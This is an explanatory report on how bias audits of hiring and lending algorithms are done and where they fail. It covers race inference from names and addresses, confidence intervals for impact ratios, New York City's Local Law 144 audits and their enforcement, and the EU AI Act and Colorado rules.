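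Suppose that 30 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 70 per cent are white. An applicant with that surname lives in an area with 0.02 per cent of the country's Black people and 0.005 per cent of its white people. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 for Black and 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0035 for white, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 0.006 / 0.0095, or 63 per cent. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

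Xin and colleagues took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered, and tested a version of BISG that also uses first names. When each voter was given the most probable label, 65 per cent of the 433,825 Black voters were labelled correctly and 32 per cent were labelled "White". In Florida, BISG was wrong for 15.1 per cent of all voters and for 99 per cent of those in the category "Other", according to *STRATA* (2025). BISG is also weak for people with uncommon surnames because, as *ℓBISG* (2026) points out, it has only their address to use.

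Errors like these can change an audit's result. The hypothetical lender approves 56 per cent of group A and 44 per cent of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.786. Suppose the auditor has to guess which group each person belongs to and mislabels 300 of the 1,000 people in B and 100 of the 1,000 in A, with approved and rejected applicants in each group equally likely to be mislabelled. The people labelled A are now 900 from A and 300 from B, and the lender approved 53 per cent of them. The people labelled B are 700 from B and 100 from A, and the lender approved 45.5 per cent of them. The ratio rises to 0.86, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule even though its decisions are the same.

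Random mislabelling always shrinks the gap in this way, but real errors depend on where people live and can also widen it. Xin and colleagues matched each North Carolina voter with the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Random mislabelling should have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with the inferred labels it was $3.42. The voters labelled Black probably lived in heavily Black areas, where premiums were high, more often than Black voters in general did. Because the premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex, errors linked to address would matter more here than in many other audits.

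Some auditors split each decision by the probability that the applicant belongs to each race, instead of assigning the applicant a single label. If an applicant with a 63 per cent chance of being Black is refused a loan, the auditor counts 0.63 of a Black refusal and 0.37 of a white one. This still hides part of the gap if the lender treats Black and white applicants with similar names and addresses differently, because the method spreads each refusal over both groups. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, cite work by Greenwald and colleagues on small-business loans. The racial gap in approvals was estimated at 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 with a method that inferred race from photographs.

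Fisher and colleagues at the company Stratyfy propose measuring how the approval rate changes as applicants' estimated probability of being Black rises. This works only if the information used to estimate race affects approval through race alone. Addresses may not meet this condition, since a lender may care about local incomes for other reasons, so the researchers use surnames without addresses and adjust the estimates for income. In tests on partly simulated data based on Los Angeles mortgage records, the usual method's typical error in the Black–white impact ratio was 10.6 percentage points, enough to make a true ratio of 0.85 look like 0.74. The new method reduced the error to 2.2 points.

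Companies still use simpler methods. When Meta checks how it delivers advertisements, it assigns a user a race whenever the BISG probability for that race passes 50 per cent. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that an audit that ignores the errors in this step may understate disparities.

### Auditing with restricted data

Race and credit records are sensitive, so companies also limit what an auditor can see. LinkedIn splits the information between two teams. One holds the BISG estimates, combined with members' own answers, some of which a program has randomly changed to protect members' privacy. The other holds the scores LinkedIn's software gave members. The first team adds up the scores for each race while they are encrypted, and the second decrypts only the totals. Neither team sees a person's identity, estimated race and score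 together. Osoba and colleagues show that this works at the scale of a large company, but encryption doesn't make the BISG estimates more accurate.

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how such restrictions affect an audit's accuracy. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and another to predict health coverage in New York. They then compared audits of both models using full data with audits using worse data.

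An auditor who received only each group's counts of correct and incorrect predictions, with random noise added for privacy, rarely reached a wrong conclusion unless the noise was extreme or the sample small. Audits based on individual records were less reliable. In one test where the true gap in selection rates was 7 percentage points, more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25 per cent of samples of 500.

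Synthetic data, which some consultancies recommend for audits, did worst. It consists of artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. Every generator that Zaccour and colleagues tried understated the disparities in the real data, and data from one of them, PrivBayes, showed parity however large the true gap was. An auditor who can't get real individual records would therefore do better to ask for totals with noise added than for synthetic records, but couldn't use those totals to investigate what causes a gap.

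A company can affect an audit's result by picking the sample, and Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that providers should not select the evidence without outside scrutiny.

### The margin of error in an impact ratio

Even with perfect records for every applicant, an auditor has to allow for chance. This year's applicants are a sample of those who might have applied, and a slightly different set would have produced a different ratio.

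A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Let x be the number of approvals and n the number of applicants in each group, so that the impact ratio R is (x_B / n_B) / (x_A / n_A). A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm, ln R, which has a standard error of about

SE = √(1/x_B − 1/n_B + 1/x_A − 1/n_A)

For the lender, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/440 − 1/1,000 + 1/560 − 1/1,000) = 0.045. The logarithm of the ratio, 0.786, is −0.241. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives −0.330 and −0.152, and exponentiating these gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.72 to 0.86. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

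Since the whole interval is below 1, the auditor can be fairly confident that the lender approves group B less often. But the interval includes 0.8, so the auditor can't tell whether the lender's true ratio meets the four-fifths rule. The table shows the intervals for the same two approval rates with different numbers of applicants.

| Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
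|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.786 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.786 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.786 | 0.59 to 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.786 | 0.57 to 1.08 |

The smaller group largely determines the interval's width, so adding applicants from A barely narrows it if B has only 50 applicants. This particularly affects auditors who combine traits, because there are fewer Black women over 50 than there are women. With any realistic sample, it is also hard to tell whether a ratio this close to the 0.8 threshold is truly above or below it. The auditor would need more than 24,000 applicants in each group to put 0.8 outside the interval.

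An audit's confidence intervals account only for sampling error. If the auditor guessed applicants' race or measured the wrong outcome, a larger sample narrows the intervals but doesn't remove the resulting error.

### The process around the tool

Software often makes only part of a decision. Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, matches jobseekers with vacancies through TalentClue, a commercial search platform. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits the whole process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

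The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, where the available filters include sex and age.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews them and writes a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

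The agency keeps no record of the keywords, the profiles the search left out, or the analyst's reasons. TalentClue's vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks people.

Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, giving an impact ratio of about 0.93. Even this figure is somewhat uncertain, because the agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist.

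The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by salary and hours:

| Vacancies | Women's impact ratio in shortlisting |
|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 0.76 |

In the middle salary band, analysts shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men. Women also matched with vacancies that paid an average of €1,147 a year less, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The dataset included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach older candidates, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

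An audit can establish little about a small group, as the results for non-binary candidates show. Their shortlisting rate was 3.51 per cent, against 11.89 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.295. But that rate comes from only ten shortlistings in 285 records, and the formula above gives an interval of about 0.16 to 0.54 for the ratio. The true interval is probably wider, because the formula treats each record as a separate person and one person can appear in several. Galdón-Clavell also reports that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. At the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5 per cent, it would have forwarded only one or two, so zero could easily be chance.

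The audit can't show which stage caused the gaps. The data contain no qualifications, skills or work experience, and 24 per cent of the records lack gender. Men and women may have registered with different experience or for different kinds of work, and the paper acknowledges that it can't separate the make-up of the candidate pool from the effects of the platform and the analysts. Galdón-Clavell therefore goes too far in arguing that, because analysts choose the matches, candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs. The audit does show that comparing only overall hiring rates would have missed large differences in who got shortlisted for better jobs.

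The audit's date would also have affected its result. In 2017, men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's, but by 2022 the gap was less than 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. That fall explains only part of the change, because halving both rates would have narrowed the gap only to about 3.2 points. If there were equal numbers of men and women in both years, women's impact ratio rose from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9. An auditor using the four-fifths rule would have failed the agency in 2017 and passed it in 2022, although there is no record that anyone retrained the software or deliberately changed the process in between.

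## What New York City's mandatory bias audits have shown

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have a bias audit done every year on tools that help decide whom to hire or promote. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. Employers have to publish the results, so outsiders can check what the audits measure and how many employers do them.

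### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules take that phrase to mean that the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If a shop counts a program's score for an applicant as 40 per cent of its decision and two interviews as 30 per cent each, the law applies. It wouldn't apply to a shop that used the same program but counted all three equally.

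An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates ten business days before using the tool, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

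If a tool advances or rejects applicants, or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. In both cases, the auditor then converts the rates into impact ratios.

The calculation for scores can miss a gap because it compares the shares of each group that score above the median, and few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the two sets of scores form bell curves of the same width, but the men's average is slightly higher. If 550 men and 450 women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But if the employer interviews only the top 10 per cent, about 122 men and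 78 women get interviews, and the ratio falls to 0.64. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

The required figures cover only sex and race or ethnicity, not age, disability or pregnancy. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids publishing ratios based on a handful of people, but it often leaves an audit with no results for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians or Alaska Natives.

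Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply. A separate agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the ban on discrimination itself. Wright and colleagues interpret the law as an attempt to reduce bias through publicity. If applicants could avoid biased tools and federal regulators could see the evidence, employers would have a reason to buy fairer tools.

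### How few employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a keen job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Wright and colleagues report that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses.

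The 95 per cent of employers for which the students found no audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use these tools, some may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition, and some may have put the audit where the students couldn't find it. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

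Other employers probably had results and kept them private. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8 in two categories, and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it. Companies have a financial reason to withhold bad results. At $1,500 a day, fines for a year without a published audit would total at most $547,500 if it counted as a single violation, but a bad ratio could help applicants win a much larger discrimination suit. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact in 2026 only partly weakens this motive, because applicants can still sue.

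The reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues report that 96 per cent were above 0.8, but nine out of 386 implies nearly 98 per cent. Both figures are shares of ratios, not of audits or employers, and they probably make the tools look fairer than they are, because employers could withhold bad results. Auditors in the companion study thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. This was only their impression, but they had seen results that the public hadn't.

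### What the published audits report

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. A report is the document that an employer or vendor posts, and an audit is the set of results for one tool and one type of job. The reports covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry survey had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants.

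Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure and the earlier study's can both be right because they count different things. Many audits can contain a low ratio even when few ratios are low. A complete audit has 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations. The most-selected group in each of these three breakdowns has a ratio of 1, which leaves 20 that can fall below 0.8. If each of the 20 had an independent 3 per cent chance of doing so, 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 per cent, of audits would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough guide, because ratios in the same audit aren't independent.

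All of the low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41 per cent of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59 per cent showed no clear pattern.

Auditors also differed in which group they used as the benchmark. The city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54 per cent of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, which audited HireVue's tools for several employers and combined data in a way that sometimes made a different group the benchmark. Dividing by a lower rate makes every other group's ratio look better than it would under the city's formula.

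### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The city's rules require the auditor to state how many people were left out of the calculation, but not to estimate how including them might change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. Suppose a group has n known applicants, the tool selected s of them, and x other applicants have no recorded group. If all x belong to this group, its true selection rate must satisfy

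s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

The hypothetical lender approved 440 of 1,000 applicants in group B and 56 per cent of those in group A, which gives an impact ratio of 0.786. Suppose it also had 200 applicants whose group it didn't know. If all 200 belonged to B, B's approval rate would be between 36.7 per cent (440 / 1,200), if none of them were approved, and 53.3 per cent (640 / 1,200), if all of them were. The impact ratio would be between 0.65 and 0.95.

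Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that applicants with missing data fall into each group in the same proportions as everyone else. Under this assumption, 100 of the lender's 200 applicants with missing data would be in group B.

| Assumption about the unknown applicants | Range of the lender's impact ratio | Published ratios that could be below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group in question | 0.65 to 0.95 | 70% |
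| They resemble the known applicants | 0.71 to 0.88 | 28% |

Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. Both include ratios that were already below 0.8, and both allow for the unlikely case in which the tool rejected everyone whose group is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues accept that these applicants probably don't all belong to one group, but they read earlier research as suggesting that the milder assumption is also unlikely to hold. Auditors could easily narrow the ranges by publishing the selection rate of applicants who didn't state their race or sex.

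### Pooled records and invented applicants

About 75 per cent of the reports used historical data, the rules' term for records of real applicants. The auditor may pool these records from several employers that use the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. Wright and colleagues describe the rule as requiring each employer to contribute its own records, but Gerchick and colleagues point out that an employer could rely on an audit that includes very little or none of its own data.

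Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. Another employer sets a higher cut-off for the same tool and advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. The second employer's impact ratio is 0.5, but both employers could post the pooled ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably because the reports relied on the same analysis. The reports didn't explain the overlap, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

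A new tool has no records of past applicants for an auditor to use, as one commenter pointed out in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*. The final rules let auditors use "test data" when there are too few real records, and auditors did so in 16 per cent of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the type of data used in another 9 per cent.

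The rules define test data only as data that isn't historical, and some auditors took advantage of this by generating applicants' scores with a standard random-number function in the programming language Python. Random scores give every group an impact ratio close to 1 if the sample is large enough, but they provide no information about the tool because the tool didn't produce them. In another report, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

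Companies still presented such results as reassuring. One dashboard marked every result green, though the audit used only test data. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had given a failing result.

### From one year's audit to the next

New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* prohibits employers from using a tool if more than a year has passed since its last audit. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023, but only 13 were followed by one from 2024. A yearly requirement should have produced more, even though some of the other companies may have stopped using the tool and any report from the last weeks of 2023 wasn't yet due for replacement when the search ended in early November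 2024.

New audit reports didn't always use new data. The 2023 and 2024 reports on HackerRank's plagiarism detector appear to use data from the same period. But the second report on RippleMatch's scoring tool used more recent data, and the second on Paradox's tools combined recent and older data.

The one-year limit runs from the date of the audit, however old the data are. If an auditor analysed data on 2022 applicants in January 2024, the employer could rely on the result until January 2025, even if the vendor had replaced the model in the meantime.

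Mixing old and new data also conceals change. Suppose a tool advances 40 per cent of men every year, but its rate for women falls from 40 to 30 per cent. The new year's data alone would give an impact ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the auditor adds the previous year's records and the same number of women applied in both years, the women's rate becomes 35 per cent and the ratio 0.875, so the tool appears to satisfy the rule.

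Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues began saving permanent copies when they noticed this. By then, one report had disappeared from its website before they could preserve it properly.

Even when both years' reports are still available, they are hard to compare. The reports included no version number or other indication of whether the tool had changed substantially. In 62 per cent of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job the tool was for, and in 86 per cent they couldn't find the date when the employer first used it, although the law requires employers to disclose that date. If the ratio for Black applicants rose from 0.78 to 0.88 between two reports, the vendor might have improved the model, different employers might have joined the pool, or different people might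 have applied.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every report to a public city archive and keep old reports online. Each report would state the tool's version, its date of first use and the period the data cover. This would make it much easier to spot a change in the model, but not to separate its effects from those of a change in the applicants. The reports also wouldn't show who was hired, because the required figures cover only the tool's output.

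### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mainly enforces consumer and workplace rules and had no experience with this kind of work. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task. Mayuga said the department had received few complaints and would continue to prioritize education.

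The low number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

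The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, several of which could have come from one company. They involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review could identify employers that had published no audit.

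The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law. It also didn't routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the yearly deadline and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It is hard to see how the department could know that violations were rare without looking for them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department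 no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had that power.

Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a new research division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The City Council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026), but none of these steps changes what an audit has to contain.

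### The case for the law

Critics could document most of these faults only because the law had made the audits public. O'Neil Risk Consulting's report on HireVue gave no details of its data, but the reports employers now post on HireVue's tools include applicant numbers and impact ratios by group, which outsiders can compare and challenge. Gerchick and colleagues combined all 116 audits into an open dataset, with code for adding later ones. The dataset is the first public body of evidence of its kind, and anyone drafting a similar law can use it to learn which rules employers avoided or misunderstood.

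Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Some employers decided they didn't need the tools. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) found that companies had given them up even though the city wasn't enforcing the law.

It isn't clear that replacing the software with people helps applicants, because the people may discriminate more. Wright and colleagues therefore argue that employers should publish the same figures for their human process. Without those figures, an applicant who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether a recruiter would be fairer.

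## Other laws on algorithmic discrimination and how they treat time

New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of a hiring tool every year. The European Union requires checks before a provider releases a system and monitoring afterward. Most American law forbids discrimination and leaves companies to decide whether and when to test for it. None of these laws requires a company to find out what happened years later to the people its system turned down.

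### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Deman (2026) explains that the EU passed the act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market, so legislators used the methods of product-safety law. Most of the requirements therefore fall on the provider and apply before release.

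The main duty on bias concerns data. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against any they find. They must pay particular attention to feedback loops, "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must also address their assumptions about what the data measure. The maker of a system like the US hospital software would have to consider whether cost was a fair stand-in for medical need.

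Article 10 doesn't specify a fairness criterion or threshold. If the hypothetical lender operated in Europe, it would have to look for bias, but it couldn't determine from the article whether equal error rates make an impact ratio of 0.786 acceptable.

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against all the act's requirements, including those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For every stand-alone category except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* has providers do this themselves, without an outside body. A company that sells the same hiring tool in New York and Paris would therefore need an independent auditor only for New York. The Commission can bring in outside assessors later.

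Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The lender would therefore have to do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. The assessment describes who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. The deployer sends the results to the regulator and updates the information if it thinks something has changed.

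Article 27 is the closest the act comes to covering long-run effects. A lender might write that borrowers who default could struggle to get credit for years, but the article doesn't require it to check later how many did.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

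CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that drew on support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The retailer then becomes the provider, with a provider's duties.

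CERRE finds it unclear whether routine changes would count. The retailer might retrain the tool on the latest twelve months of applications or lower the cut-off for the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. Any of these could change how the tool treats different groups.

Planned changes are exempt if the provider described them in the first assessment, and CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to describe them. Suppose the lender documents that yearly retraining may move each group's approval rate by up to five percentage points. If A's rate rose from 56 to 61 per cent and B's fell from 44 to 39, both changes would be within the limit, but the impact ratio would drop from 0.786 to 0.64. A regulator might reject such a loose limit, or one that ignored the gap between the groups, but Article 43 doesn't specify how tight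 the limit has to be.

The definition also covers only changes to the system. Women's impact ratio in Barcelona rose without any recorded change to the software. A fall of the same size caused by a change in the applicants wouldn't trigger a new assessment.

A system can get worse because someone updated a different one. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its documents allow, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

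CERRE recommends official guidance with worked examples and criteria, including whether an update significantly affects bias. That criterion would help when software is retrained, but not when only the applicants change.

### Monitoring after release

The act covers some of these cases through monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which would include the hospital's alarms.

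This duty is stronger than a yearly audit in one respect, since a provider can't ignore a problem until the next audit is due. But Article 72 doesn't specify which figures to calculate, how often to calculate them or how large a gap requires action. Under the original act, a binding template for monitoring plans was due by February 2026. Under the amended version, guidance that includes a template is due by 2 September 2027.

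Article 72 also concerns the system's performance and compliance, which differ from its effect on people. A provider could monitor a credit model's error rates for ten years without learning whether rejected applicants found loans elsewhere or what happened to borrowers after they defaulted.

Deployers have a smaller role. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must tell the provider and the regulator and stop using it. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An employer that kept the logs for only six months couldn't use them to compare this year's applicants with last year's.

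A bank that follows the governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the deployer's monitoring duty, and it keeps its logs under that law too. The financial regulator's requirements may therefore determine whether anyone monitors a bank's loan approvals by group.

### The EU's 2026 amendments

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

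The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before the new date has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2027 indefinitely without meeting the requirements, as long as nobody substantially modified it. Over time, the tool's original test data would resemble the people applying less and less.

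The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. The original act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this permission to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. The preamble's reasoning is that a deployer's own actions can cause bias, and that a lower-risk tool, such as one that scores applications for public permits, can still exclude people.

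The Commission had proposed letting companies use sensitive data when "necessary", but legislators restored the original test of "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Before using sensitive data, a company must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. Companies should often be able to show this, because synthetic records performed badly when Zaccour and colleagues tested them.

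Two other conditions could hinder long-term study. Other parties are not allowed to access the data, which makes it hard to give individual records to an outside auditor. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A lender that corrected a bias in the first year would have to delete its records of applicants' ethnicity, so it couldn't use them in the fifth year to compare how ethnic groups had fared. For deployers and for systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

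### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 act came closer than any other American law to requiring repeated checks beyond hiring. It covered important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and education, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Workforce Bulletin reported that the deployer, or a contractor it hired, had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification.

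None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026, and in April Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027. xAI's challenge could still delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

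The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires no impact assessments or testing. A deployer must tell people when it uses an automated system in such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

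Colorado's rules on updates are more useful to an auditor. Developers must notify deployers of any update likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in a way that matters for its intended use. Unlike the EU, Colorado makes no exception for planned updates. Developers must also keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, and a rejected applicant can ask which version the deployer used. New York's published audits lacked this information. But Colorado's records would show only when the system changed, because the law doesn't require anyone to calculate how the change affected each group.

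The privacy group EPIC objects to the repeal in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) because legislators removed the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the state's attorney general. It adds that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce what is left. xAI, by contrast, had argued that the 2024 act violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. Polis had signed that act despite worrying about the burden on technology companies and objecting that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent.

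His point about intent is weak, since US employment law has covered unintended disparate impact for decades. The burden is a more serious concern, especially for small companies, and New York's experience suggests that a yearly audit requirement can produce few audits if nobody enforces it. Supporters of the new law can also point out that developers and deployers are still liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes.

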